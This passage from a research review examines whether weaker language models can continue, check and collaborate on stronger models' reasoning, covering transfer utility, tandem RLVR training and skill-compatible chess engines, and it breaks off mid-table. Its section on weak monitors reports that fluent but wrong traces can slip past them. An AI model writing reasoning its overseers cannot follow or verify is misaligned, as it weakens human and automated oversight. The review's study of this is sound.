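Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate and most efficient models rank lowest for transfer utility. They report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and first-order transfer utility. The individual results are less tidy. In this table the models run from most to least accurate, and the last three columns are for MATH alone:

| Model | Accuracy, all datasets | Rank in transfer utility | Tokens per trace | Transfer utility | Transfer utility without leaked answers |
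|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 581 | 34.7% | 29.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 748 | 35.9% | 32.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 2,164 | 60.0% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 3,456 | 54.9% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 10 | 1,318 | 40.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 2,092 | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 | 684 | 34.2% | 34.6% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 4,471 | 57.7% | 58.0% |
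| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 2,377 | 43.0% | 46.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 610 | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 1,311 | 52.8% | 55.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 593 | 39.1% | 37.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fits the conclusion well because it is the most accurate model and ranks 11th of 12 in transfer utility. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranks third in accuracy and first in transfer utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranks fourth in accuracy and third in transfer utility. Magistral-Small, which has the lowest transfer utility, ranks only seventh in accuracy.

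The correlation of −0.39 also depends on pooling the three datasets, which gives 36 combinations of model and dataset. The strong models averaged about 83% on MATH and 50% on GPQA. The weak readers averaged higher on GPQA (55%) than on MATH (45%), perhaps partly because GPQA's multiple-choice answers can be guessed. That difference between datasets produces a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility are unrelated within each dataset. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and overall transfer utility is only about −0.17. Within single datasets, the correlation is no stronger than about −0.3. With 12 models, a correlation would have to be nearly 0.6 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance.

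Roytburg and colleagues give a narrow confidence interval for the correlation, from −0.42 to −0.36, but they calculated it by resampling traces from the same 12 models, so it gives little indication of what the correlation would be for 12 other models. They also stopped the strong models at 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the accuracy of models that write long traces. Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B averaged 6,816 tokens on GPQA and got only 29% right. Since models with long traces tended to have high transfer utility, this limit could have made the correlation more negative.

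The data suggest that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether a weaker model can finish its work. The two GPT-OSS models are very accurate, but their traces give a weaker model relatively little to continue from. The data don't establish that better models write less usable traces.

### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces had higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.68, possibly because a model that writes more leaves out fewer steps. But half of a long trace is also more text than half of a short one, so the model that wrote it had more chances to mention the answer.

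To test how much of the ranking came from length, Roytburg and colleagues predicted each model's transfer utility from its average trace length, then reranked the models by the difference between actual and predicted scores. Over all 36 combinations, the new ranking agreed fairly well with the old one (0.73). The agreement was strong for LSAT (0.80) but weak for MATH (0.41) and GPQA (0.44), so much of the ranking on those two datasets can't be separated from length. On GPQA, the researchers also divided the traces by number of tokens instead of sentences, which changed the ranking only moderately.

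Copied answers can also raise the score. On MATH, the answer typically first appeared about 87% of the way through a trace, but in about 16% of traces it appeared before the halfway point. The researchers used a program to find where the answer first appeared and recalculated transfer utility from the text before it. They used a language model to find leaked answers in the other two datasets. Some scores rose after the recalculation because the new averages cover different parts of the traces.

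Kimi-K2-Thinking lost the most when leaked answers were removed, falling from first place to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on LSAT. Much of its apparent advantage therefore came from stating the answer early. After the removal, OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three datasets, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked second or third. The detectors missed some leaks, including about a quarter of those in a hand-checked sample of MATH sentences, so the corrected scores probably still reflect some copying.

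A further test used traces that had led to wrong answers. Readers did 33 percentage points worse on average with these traces, but they still reached the right answer more often when continuing the work of models whose correct traces had been easy to continue. If readers had only copied, wrong traces from the models with the highest transfer utility should have misled them most. The useful part of those models' traces evidently included more than the final answer.

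R1's high rank is compatible with its sometimes illegible reasoning. Jose found illegible text mostly late in the trace and on harder questions, while Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer on problems the strong models had solved. A model that sometimes writes illegible text can still give a weak reader more usable reasoning than one whose traces are short and tidy.

The rankings also changed little with stronger readers. Llama-3.3-70B, which could solve many more of the problems alone, produced rankings that correlated with Phi-3-Mini's at 0.92 on a set of MATH problems and 0.81 on GPQA. Transfer utility therefore seems to measure how easily models in general can continue a trace, more than how hard it is for weak models in particular. Model family also affects the scores. When the researchers replaced Phi-3-Mini with Qwen2.5-14B on the MATH problems, scores rose by 33 points for traces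 from models built on Qwen and by 24 points for the rest. A model may be better at continuing text that resembles its own, which would give the base model an advantage over an unrelated reader of the same ability.

### Continuing a trace and checking one

Roytburg and colleagues then asked whether traces that are easy to continue are also easy to check. They showed a weak model a problem and a complete trace and asked whether the reasoning was fully correct. Some incorrect traces contained natural mistakes, on problems that most of the strong models had failed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro created the others by inserting an error into a correct trace and carrying it through to a wrong answer. The weak models were Phi, Llama-3.2-1B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3.

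Two measures matter here. Precision is the share of the traces a monitor rejects that really are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong traces that it rejects. If a monitor rejects ten traces, eight of them wrong, while there are 20 wrong traces altogether, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. For Phi, the correlations with the transfer utility of the model that wrote the trace were:

| Dataset | Errors | Precision | Precision, adjusted for length | Recall |
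|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Inserted | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| MATH | Natural | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| LSAT | Inserted | 0.82 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| LSAT | Natural | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| GPQA | Inserted | 0.77 | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| GPQA | Natural | −0.31 | −0.15 | −0.69 |

On MATH, Phi was better at checking the models whose traces were easier to continue. It caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's natural mistakes but only 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's. A weak checker may be able to redo one short algebraic step at a time, and it can't do that if the strong model has skipped the step.

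Roytburg and colleagues describe the MATH result as holding for all three monitors, which is true for precision but not for F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For OLMo, the correlation between F1 and transfer utility is 0.84 with inserted errors but only 0.14 with natural ones. For Llama, it is −0.61 with inserted errors. Llama did no better than guessing on MATH, so its results are hard to interpret.

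On LSAT, Phi raised fewer false alarms about traces that were easier to continue, but it did not catch more of the inserted errors. On GPQA, the monitors were close to guessing. A reader who doesn't know the chemistry can't check a claim about it from the trace alone. Easily continued traces may even be harder to check on GPQA. Phi accepted all of Kimi-K2-Thinking's naturally incorrect traces but rejected 35% of GPT-OSS-20B's. Fluent, thorough reasoning that helps readers finish a correct solution may also lead them to accept a wrong one.

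Transfer utility therefore predicts how well a weak model can check a trace, but mainly when the weak model can verify each step itself. Roytburg and colleagues also note that their evidence is correlational, so raising a model's transfer utility might not make its mistakes easier to catch.

### Solving a maze together

Unlike a reader of a finished trace, a weaker model in conversation with a stronger one can ask questions, such as what a step means, and the stronger one can adapt. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in conversation on small mazes that most of them could at least partly solve alone.

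Each maze was a six-by-six grid. Two models received copies of it with different cells hidden, so that together they had the whole map. They had to agree on every move and could exchange up to 50 messages in any format. A third model extracted the agreed route from the conversation, and a program compared it with the real maze.

The score gives credit for partial progress:

weighted outcome = (a − b) / a

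Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route has eight steps and the pair stops two steps from the goal, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that ends farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

For comparison, each model also solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. The second condition tested whether a model had trouble combining two maps even without a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with the partial maps than with the full one, but nearly all of them did even worse when working with an identical copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap.

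Since the two partners were the same model, the drop can't come from a difference in ability. Many failures came from misunderstandings about the map. In one conversation, a copy of xAI's Grok-3 gave coordinates as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates in either order, so the mistake wasn't apparent at first.

Davidson and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to collaborate better than ordinary ones, and larger models better than smaller ones, with some exceptions. GPT-5 performed almost as well with a copy of itself as it did alone, even on 10-by-10 mazes. Small models distilled from larger ones had some of the biggest drops in performance.

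Companies commonly train thinking models with RLVR, so these models should have done worse if RLVR generally made models incompatible with partners. But thinking models also tend to be newer and more capable in other ways, so the result doesn't show that RLVR improves collaboration. It also doesn't show that their reasoning is easy to follow, because the partner read only the messages, and a thinking model can send a clear message after reasoning in a way nobody else could follow.

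### Who should begin

Davidson and colleagues also paired OpenAI's o3, a thinking model, with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini. The pair scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did.

The opening messages suggest why. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, asked for the information it lacked and proposed what to do next. When GPT-4.1-mini went first, it explained some symbols but did not define coordinates or clearly state its starting position. In reply, o3 partly copied this style and planned only a few steps ahead instead of reconstructing the whole map. It could have asked to start again with a clearer system, but it often adapted to the weaker model's poor start.

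The researchers used this in a method they call relay inference. In one version, o3 and a weak model exchanged a few messages, and then a second copy of the weak model took o3's place. A single opening message from o3 substantially improved the results for both GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When o3 wrote that message, it had seen only its own partial map, so it couldn't have told them the route. It gave them a way of describing the maze that they could follow.

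In the reverse version, two copies of a weak model began and o3 later replaced one of them. This helped less, and the benefit shrank the longer the weak models talked before the switch. If a strong model can be used only briefly, these results favour using it at the start, but they come from one kind of puzzle and one strong model.

A stronger partner doesn't always help a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did no better with the stronger GPT-4.1 than with a copy of itself, although it did well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from its own family. Shared training may have made Flash easier for Flash-Lite to work with, as may also be the case when Qwen models read Qwen traces.

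### Where conversations fail

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended the maze design to 32 tasks. The tasks involved finding routes, answering questions about relationships, or solving constraint puzzles, such as assigning items without breaking a set of rules. For each of 11 models, the researchers took the score of one copy with all the information and subtracted the score of two copies with half each. The difference is a compatibility gap for a model whose partner is a copy of itself.

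Every model lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint puzzles. The weakest models lost about half of what they could achieve alone, and more capable models lost steadily less. Like the maze results, this is the opposite of what we would expect if more capable models were generally harder to work with.

Sun and colleagues traced the failures to four kinds of mistake. The models stated facts that neither had been given, did not ask for facts they lacked, did not combine their information before deciding, or accepted a partner's answer without working it out again. Several of these mistakes often occurred in the same conversation. A language model labelled the mistakes, and its labels agreed reasonably well with those of human experts on a sample.

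The researchers then added instructions to the prompt telling the models to avoid all four mistakes. This recovered about 38% of the loss (95% confidence interval roughly 24% to 52%). When they left out only the instruction to work through the answer again, the recovery fell to about 10%. Since the models improved without retraining, a good part of the loss comes from their default behavior and not from an inability to understand each other.

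Sun and colleagues also paired three strong models with GPT-4.1-nano, a very weak one. These are the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Strong model | With a copy of itself | With GPT-4.1-nano, strong model first | With GPT-4.1-nano, weak model first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.802 | 0.728 | 0.718 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.869 | 0.731 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5 | 0.932 | 0.706 | 0.756 |

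Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.352, and replacing one copy with a strong model roughly doubled that score. The choice of strong model made very little difference. GPT-5 scored 13 points more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro when each worked with a copy of itself, but less than one point more when each worked with GPT-4.1-nano, averaged over both orders.

This is some of the most direct evidence in these experiments that a gain in a strong model's own performance may not benefit a weaker partner. But it comes from only three strong models, and the weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, held half the information in every task. If it misreported its half, even a perfect partner might not have recovered. The table also gives little support to the rule that the stronger model should begin. The order made almost no difference for Claude or DeepSeek, and GPT-5 did better when the weak model went first.

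### What a model adds to a team

These pairs needed each other because neither had all the information. In many practical systems, every model sees the whole problem and the system combines their answers. Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional RL*, asked whether a model that does well alone also adds more to a system like that. They measured its contribution by removing it:

contribution = score of the whole team − score of the team without the model

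The study tested five groups of models on 12 datasets, with 12 ways of combining the models in a group, such as debate or sending each question to one member. These methods fell into three types, which gave 15 combinations of group and type. In 12 of the 15, a model's solo score had no statistically significant relation to its contribution. In the other three, the relation was weak, with correlations no larger than 0.29.

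This is compatible with the finding that stronger models lose less when they collaborate, because the two studies measure different things. Suppose three models each solve the same 80% of problems. Removing any one of them leaves the team at 80%, so each has a contribution of zero, however clear its reasoning. A weaker model that solves a few problems the others can't would contribute more. The groups also contained models of broadly similar kinds, so ability varied less and any correlation with it would be harder to detect. The result is a good reason not to choose team members by solo score alone, but it doesn't show that weaker models can't use what stronger ones write.

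### One model before and after reinforcement learning

Nearly all these tests, like the comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, compare different models, so they can't isolate the effect of RLVR. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranks third in transfer utility, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs with no reinforcement learning stage of its own, ranks tenth. The gap isn't clear evidence that reinforcement learning makes traces easier to continue, because R1 is also a far larger model with different pretraining.

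Feng and colleagues made one comparison that avoids this problem. They trained Qwen 3.6 27B further on eight tasks, rewarding it for its own answers, and used GRPO for one version and DAPO for another. They placed the original and the trained versions in a team with three larger models, which stayed frozen, and scored the team's answers. With three ways of combining the models, this gave 24 settings.

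By their count, the team did better with the GRPO version than with the original in 19 settings, and with the DAPO version in 21. The average improvement was about 1 to 3 percentage points, depending on how the models worked together. Training a model to answer correctly on its own therefore usually improved the team's results slightly.

Training did not always help the team. On a set of multilingual questions, DAPO raised the model's own score by 6.2 points, but under one method the team's score fell by 3.6 points. The researchers also tested the trained models on olympiad mathematics problems not used in training, where the team scored 20 points lower with the GRPO version than with the original and 25 points lower with the DAPO version. On questions in computational biology, the DAPO version made no difference. So training that helps the team on familiar tasks can greatly lower its score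 on unfamiliar ones. Because the team's score depends only on its final answer, it doesn't show whether the trained model explained itself badly or proposed worse answers.

The experiment provides limited evidence about weaker readers for two reasons. First, the original Qwen 3.6 was already a finished model that may have had RLVR, so the comparison measures only the effect of additional reinforcement learning. Second, the partners were larger than the model in training, so the experiment tests how RLVR changes a smaller model's ability to help larger ones, rather than a strong model's ability to help a weak one.

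Feng and colleagues also tried changing the reward. In their method, compositional reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward when the team's final answer is good, even if its own answer was wrong. Ideally the reward for an attempt would be the model's contribution, R − b, where R is the team's score on that attempt and b is the score its partners would get without it. Measuring b would mean running the team again for every problem. But GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem, and b is the same for all of them:

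(R − b) − (mean of R − b) = R − mean of R

So b cancels out, and the researchers could simply use the team's score as the reward.

The team did better with this version than with the original in all 24 settings, with average gains of 4 to 5.4 points. On the unfamiliar olympiad problems, where training on solo answers had done so much damage, the team gained 7.5 points. The model also did better alone in 21 of the 24 settings, by 5.3 points on average. At least for a model working with stronger partners, training it to be useful to others did not generally make it worse on its own.

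## Training experiments in which a strong model takes turns with a weaker one

Tandem training rewards a strong model (the senior) for the answers it produces with a weaker one (the junior). Feng and colleagues also rewarded a model for its team's answer, but its partners were larger than it was. In tandem training, the senior and junior write each solution together, switching at random moments, and only the senior learns from the result. The senior can't predict when the junior will take over, so it does best if it always leaves the work in a state from which the junior can continue.

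### Chess with a weak partner

The method began in chess, where the strongest engines often recommend moves that people can't follow up. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) had teams of two engines play each other. The standard stronger partner, or senior, was a small version of Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself. The weaker partner, or junior, was Maia 1100, which imitates human players at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site.

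The teams played in two formats. In the stochastic tag team, a coin flip before each move decided whether the senior or the junior would make it, and the two couldn't consult. In hand and brain, the senior chose the type of piece to move, such as a knight, and the junior chose the move.

Hamade and colleagues built three new seniors to compete with Leela. The tree agent searched ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. The expector considered who might make each of the next two moves (four combinations in the tag team) and picked the move with the best average chance of winning. The attuned agent was a copy of Leela that they trained further on games between teams of Leela and Maia. Only the attuned agent needed training, which makes it the closest forerunner of tandem training.

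The score was the win share, (wins + draws/2) / games, so equal teams would each get 50%. All three new seniors beat Leela's team in both formats. The expector scored highest in the tag team, with 66.5%, and the tree agent scored highest in hand and brain, with about 60%. But in ordinary chess against Leela, the expector scored 14%, the tag-team version of the attuned agent 12.5% and the tree agent 0.5%. Playing well with a weak partner is evidently a different skill from playing well alone. Being weak wasn't enough to make a senior a good partner, since teams with Maia in both roles lost to Leela's.

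The expector played slightly worse than Leela, but its junior made better moves than Leela's junior, which more than made up for the difference. On average, each of the expector's moves reduced its team's chance of winning by 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Each of its junior's moves reduced that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's junior.

Some of that difference arose because all three new seniors left the opposing junior in positions where it was likely to blunder. The win share therefore combines help for a partner with harm to an opponent. Hamade and colleagues found no immediate improvement in the moves of the attuned agent's junior compared with those of a junior paired with Leela, though the agent had a longer-term effect that favoured its team. Experiments with language models avoid combining help and harm in this way because they have no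 opponent.

The new seniors also depended on the junior's style. Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish of about the same strength. Seniors built for one of these juniors lost when paired with the other. Results were better with 23 models that each imitated a particular human player. The expector, which predicted their moves with a general Maia model of similar rating, had a median win share of 53.3% and won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of them.

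### Taking turns at words

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to written solutions. A fair coin flip before each word determined which model would write it. Both models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2. The senior had extra training on the GSM8K school mathematics problems and solved 39% of the test questions. The junior was the ordinary chat version and solved 24%.

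The senior had also learned from its training examples to repeat calculations inside double angle brackets after the equals sign, before giving the result. The junior never did this, so West and colleagues could use the notation as a measure of jargon. They trained the senior only on correct joint solutions. Within 20 updates, the share of its answers containing the notation fell from 99% to 0%. The senior's accuracy when working alone fell from 39% to 33%, still above the junior's 24%, and later settled at around 30%.

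To check whether reinforcement learning alone would have removed the notation, West and colleagues trained the senior in the same way on solutions it had written without a partner. The notation stayed in 99% of its answers, so it had disappeared in the paired training because the junior took part. Accuracy also fell without the junior, from 40% to 34%, which suggests that most of the loss came from the simple training method and not from the partner. West and colleagues suspect that discarding incorrect solutions left the senior learning mainly from easy problems.

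They then changed the method in two ways. Incorrect solutions now counted against the words in them, and the junior's words counted a fifth as much as the senior's. Accuracy stayed at around 40% and the notation still disappeared. They chose these weights using the pair's accuracy on held-out problems, without looking at the notation. This matters because a developer would not usually know in advance which habits make a model hard to follow.

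The senior also adopted the junior's language. It stopped using English within 50 updates when the junior worked in German, French or Serbian, and after 80 when the junior worked in Bulgarian. When the two models started in two different non-English languages, the senior wrote in English for a while before adopting the junior's language.

The senior may have dropped the notation because it was imitating the junior, so these changes don't show that the junior found the notation hard to follow. In the main experiments, training raised the probability of every word in a correct solution, including the junior's. The junior wrote about half of those words and never used the notation. The control doesn't rule out imitation, because it removed the junior's words as well as the need to work with the junior. Giving the junior's words less weight in training weakened imitation but did not eliminate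 it.

### Tandem training with GRPO

West, Anderson and two other researchers adapted the method to modern reinforcement learning in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Their version removes this source of imitation. The senior and junior start as identical copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The junior stays frozen, so any difference in ability between them comes from the training under study.

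At each training step, the two models together write eight solutions to a competition mathematics problem. Both models read everything written so far, and a coin flip decides which one writes each new word. In a 400-word solution, they would switch about 200 times. A checker then marks each final answer right or wrong, and standard GRPO compares the eight results.

The senior learns only from the tokens it wrote. Apart from clipping, the quantity that training minimizes is

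loss = −average of Σ A × log p_t, summed over the senior's tokens only

A is the solution's advantage within its group, and p_t is the probability the senior assigned to token t given the problem and all earlier text. The junior's tokens affect A, because they can make the final answer right or wrong, but training doesn't directly make the senior more likely to write them. Everything else is the same as in ordinary GRPO, so any difference between the two seniors should come from writing with a partner.

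This could change what the senior learns. Suppose, as an invented example, that it can solve a type of problem with a clever substitution or with a longer standard method. Working alone, it succeeds 95% of the time with the substitution and 90% with the standard method. When the junior writes half the words, those rates fall to 50% and 80%. Ordinary GRPO would favour the substitution, while tandem training would favour the standard method, even though nobody told the senior which was easier to follow.

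The researchers chose to switch at words because, with longer units such as sentences, the senior could learn to write very long ones and keep the junior from taking part. Switching at every token could force one model to finish a word that the other had begun. A mathematical formula can run for a long time without a new word, so the program flips the coin again after 32 tokens without one.

### How much ability the pair keeps

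For the main test, the researchers used longer turns. The senior and junior alternated at every blank line, so each wrote one step of the reasoning before the other continued. They compared the tandem senior with one trained by ordinary GRPO, using two sets of American contest problems (AMC and AIME) and the benchmarks Minerva and OlympiadBench. These are the average pass@4 scores:

| Training of the senior | Senior alone | With the junior | Compatibility gap | Handoff robustness |
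|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 55.56% | 52.40% | 3.16 points | 52.40/55.56 = 94.3% |
| Tandem RLVR | 54.85% | 54.74% | 0.11 points | 54.74/54.85 = 99.8% |

The tandem senior scored almost as well with the junior as it did alone. The gap between its two scores was 3.05 points smaller than the GRPO senior's, because it scored 2.34 points higher than the GRPO senior when paired with the junior and slightly lower, by 0.71 points, when working alone.

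The standard errors of such scores are about two points, roughly as large as the improvement in the pair's score. But most of that uncertainty comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and both pairs attempted the same ones. A paired test compares the two results on each problem, so much of this variation cancels out. The paper's appendix reports such tests for AMC, AIME and Minerva:

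| Attempts allowed | Tandem pair's lead over GRPO pair | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 points | 0.005 |
| 2 | 1.72 points | 0.004 |
| 4 | 1.88 points | 0.010 |
| 8 | 2.07 points | 0.034 |

A one-sided test checks only whether the tandem pair is better. If the test also allowed for the opposite result, the p-values would double, and the lead with eight attempts would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level, though the other three leads would be. The improvement is probably real for these two seniors, but the tests don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

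Most of the lead came from the hardest problems. At pass@4, the tandem pair was 5.8 points ahead on AIME, 2.5 on AMC and only 0.2 on Minerva. When the researchers chose at random which model continued after each blank line, instead of strictly alternating the two, the lead over all four benchmarks at pass@8 shrank from 3.1 points to 1.6.

The way the researchers selected the seniors may also have helped the tandem pair. They kept the version of each senior that did best on validation problems, but they tested the GRPO senior alone and the tandem senior with its partner. Only the tandem senior was therefore selected for how well it worked with a partner, which is what this comparison measures.

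### The junior's score alone

The junior's uplift depends on what it can solve alone, but the researchers plotted those results without giving the numbers. The same laboratory had tested the same untrained model in another experiment. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's pass@4 scores were 29.18% on AIME, 64.87% on AMC, 39.61% on Minerva and 57.90% on OlympiadBench, an average of 47.9%.

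With this figure, the junior's uplift is about 4.5 points with the GRPO senior (52.4 − 47.9) and about 7 points with the tandem senior (54.7 − 47.9). Ordinary GRPO raised the senior's score by about 7.7 points, so the GRPO pair kept roughly 60% of that gain, while the tandem pair kept nearly all of its senior's gain.

The junior alone reaches about 86% of the GRPO senior's score, so 86% is the baseline for that senior's handoff robustness of 94.3%. The GRPO pair's score is also close to 51.7%, the midpoint between the two models' solo scores. One might expect roughly that result if each model wrote half the steps and neither helped the other much beyond that.

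These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different AIME and AMC problems and different programs to mark the answers. The problems seem similar in difficulty overall. In *ThinkTwice*, the same model averaged 54.8% on the four benchmarks after a different course of GRPO training, close to the GRPO senior's 55.6% here. Minerva gives a cleaner comparison because both experiments used 272 problems from it. The junior alone and the GRPO pair both scored 39.6% there, and the tandem pair scored 39.8%, so the junior apparently gained almost nothing from either senior on that benchmark.

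The junior in this design is the senior's base model, so the design also provides a comparison with the base model, which tests with unrelated models lack. Two identical copies of the base model taking turns produce the same kind of text as one copy working alone, so the junior's uplift also measures what reinforcement learning contributed to the pair. At this scale, a pair that included the base model seems to have kept more than half of the gain from ordinary RLVR.

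The senior was only about 8 points better than its partner, and each solution was limited to 3,000 tokens. In Jose's study, the most illegible text usually appeared late in traces that were often much longer and came from models with far more training. A larger difference in ability might produce a much larger compatibility gap, and this experiment can't show whether tandem training would still close it.

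### How well the junior predicts the senior

The researchers also measured legibility, defined as how well the junior can predict the senior's text. Their first measure was cross-entropy, for which the junior reads a solution that the senior wrote alone and predicts each token. Cross-entropy is the logarithm of the perplexity that Yue and colleagues used, so a lower figure again means more predictable text. The average was 0.129 for the GRPO senior and 0.118 for the tandem senior. These figures correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 88% and 89% per token, so both seniors' solutions were highly predictable to the junior. The two seniors had the same cross-entropy on AIME, where the tandem pair had its largest lead.

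The second measure, overlap, compares the models' complete predictions for the next token. It is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If the senior gives "so" a probability of 80% and "then" 20%, while the junior gives each 50%, the overlap is 50 + 20 = 70%. Average overlap with the junior was 95.7% for the GRPO senior and 97.2% for the tandem senior. The paired tests found strong statistical evidence for a difference on both measures, but they don't show whether a difference this small would matter to a reader.

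Training length may explain part of the result. The tandem senior reached its best version after 120 steps and the GRPO senior after 200, which gave the GRPO senior more time to move away from the base model. At the same training step, the junior's cross-entropy was slightly lower on the GRPO senior's text than on the tandem senior's. The tandem senior's lower cross-entropy in the main comparison is therefore weak evidence that taking turns makes text easier to predict.

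The words that changed also show why predictability is an imperfect measure of clarity. An earlier version of the paper counted tokens that the trained seniors used much more often than the junior. The GRPO senior wrote "Answer" 419 times, compared with 51 for the junior and 116 for the tandem senior, but this change in style would hardly confuse anyone. Training with the junior also didn't stop the tandem senior from developing abbreviations of its own. It wrote "dom", apparently for the domain of a function, 103 times, while the GRPO senior used it 8 times and the junior never did.

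### Why a penalty has a different effect

A simpler way to keep the senior close to the junior would be to train it alone with GRPO and add a KL penalty with the junior as the reference model. The researchers tried this too. These results from the earlier version are averages over AMC, AIME and Minerva, with the first two columns at pass@8:

| Training of the senior | Senior alone | With the junior | Cross-entropy | Overlap |
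|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 56.0% | 52.7% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 56.0% | 52.9% | 0.127 | 96.0% |
| Tandem RLVR | 55.2% | 55.8% | 0.122 | 97.3% |

The penalty made the senior's text a little more predictable but barely improved the pair's score. The revised paper reports results for more than one penalty strength: either the pair still lost about as much as with ordinary GRPO, or the text became easier to predict but both the senior and the pair became less accurate.

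The penalty applies to every difference in wording, whether or not it matters for the solution. If the senior writes "observe" where the junior would almost certainly have written "note", the penalty is high, although the junior could continue equally well from either word. But the penalty is low if the senior starts an argument that the junior can't complete, as long as it uses a phrase the junior would also be likely to write, such as "let x be the larger root". The handoff will probably fail anyway. In tandem training, the first choice wouldn't affect the reward, and the second would lower it if it led the pair to a wrong answer.

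A stronger penalty can't supply this missing information. It gives more weight to the difference between the models' predictions, but the reward still comes only from solutions that the senior wrote alone. The researchers make this argument by comparing the gradients of the two training objectives. It explains why the methods can have different effects, but not how large the difference should be. That depends on how often predictable text leads the junior to make mistakes, which they did not measure.

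Tandem training takes more computation per step because both models process every token. In the earlier version's figures, a step took about twice as long as with GRPO, but the senior needed fewer steps to reach its best result, so the total was 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. When tandem training continued beyond that point, performance fell sharply. The researchers suggest that joint solutions may fail more often once the senior differs greatly from its frozen partner, but they have not tested this explanation. This decline could become a serious obstacle for companies that want to train a model for much longer.

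### What a successful handoff shows

The researchers acknowledge that a pair can succeed without the weaker model understanding what the strong one wrote. The models might divide the work, the strong model might correct mistakes, or each might reason partly on its own.

The senior's skill at repair is especially hard to separate from its clarity because it keeps getting another turn. For example, if the junior derails 30% of solutions and the senior repairs 90% of those, the pair succeeds 97% of the time. If a clearer senior reduced derailments to 10% but repaired only 70% of them, the pair would also succeed 97% of the time. Tandem training would reward both seniors equally, though only the second would be much help to a junior that had to finish alone.

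Tests with smaller partners suggest that the senior does a good deal of the work. After training, the researchers paired both seniors with Qwen models that had not taken part in it. These are average pass@4 scores on AMC, AIME and Minerva:

| Junior in the test | With GRPO senior | With tandem senior |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.9% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.8% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (the training partner) | 49.3% | 52.1% |

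Replacing the usual weaker model with one about a seventh of its size lowered the scores by only about 4 points, although the smaller model still wrote every other step. The smaller model may have followed the strong model's reasoning well, but the strong model may also have repaired or repeated much of its work. The small models' scores when working alone would help distinguish these explanations.

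The tandem senior's lead partly carried over to the new partners, most clearly on AIME. But its text was no easier for them to predict than the GRPO senior's. With the smallest model, cross-entropy was 0.497 for the tandem senior and 0.493 for the GRPO senior. If the lead with new partners is real, it must come from something other than more predictable wording, possibly skill at repair. The researchers warn against treating these results as evidence that the benefit generalizes. In chess, too, the seniors did poorly with a partner of a different style.

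### Making the junior finish alone

A junior that has to finish the solution without further help provides a stricter test, because the senior can't come back to repair mistakes. Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, built this into the reward. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, cut off each of its solutions at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and asked a frozen Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters to complete it. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the total was

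reward = 0.1 × (senior's answer is correct) + 1.0 × (junior's answer is correct)

Each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A correct solution by the senior earns 1.1 if the junior also completes it correctly and 0.1 if the junior fails. If the senior goes wrong after the cut but the junior reaches the right answer, the solution earns 1.0. The junior's success therefore counts ten times as much as the senior's.

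One might expect this to make the senior worse at solving problems alone, but Lee and colleagues found the opposite. They compared it with the original model and with one that had ordinary RLVR. In this table, "majority" means that 64 solutions vote on the answer:

| Benchmark | Original, single / majority | Ordinary RLVR, single / majority | With transfer reward, single / majority |
|---|---|---|---|
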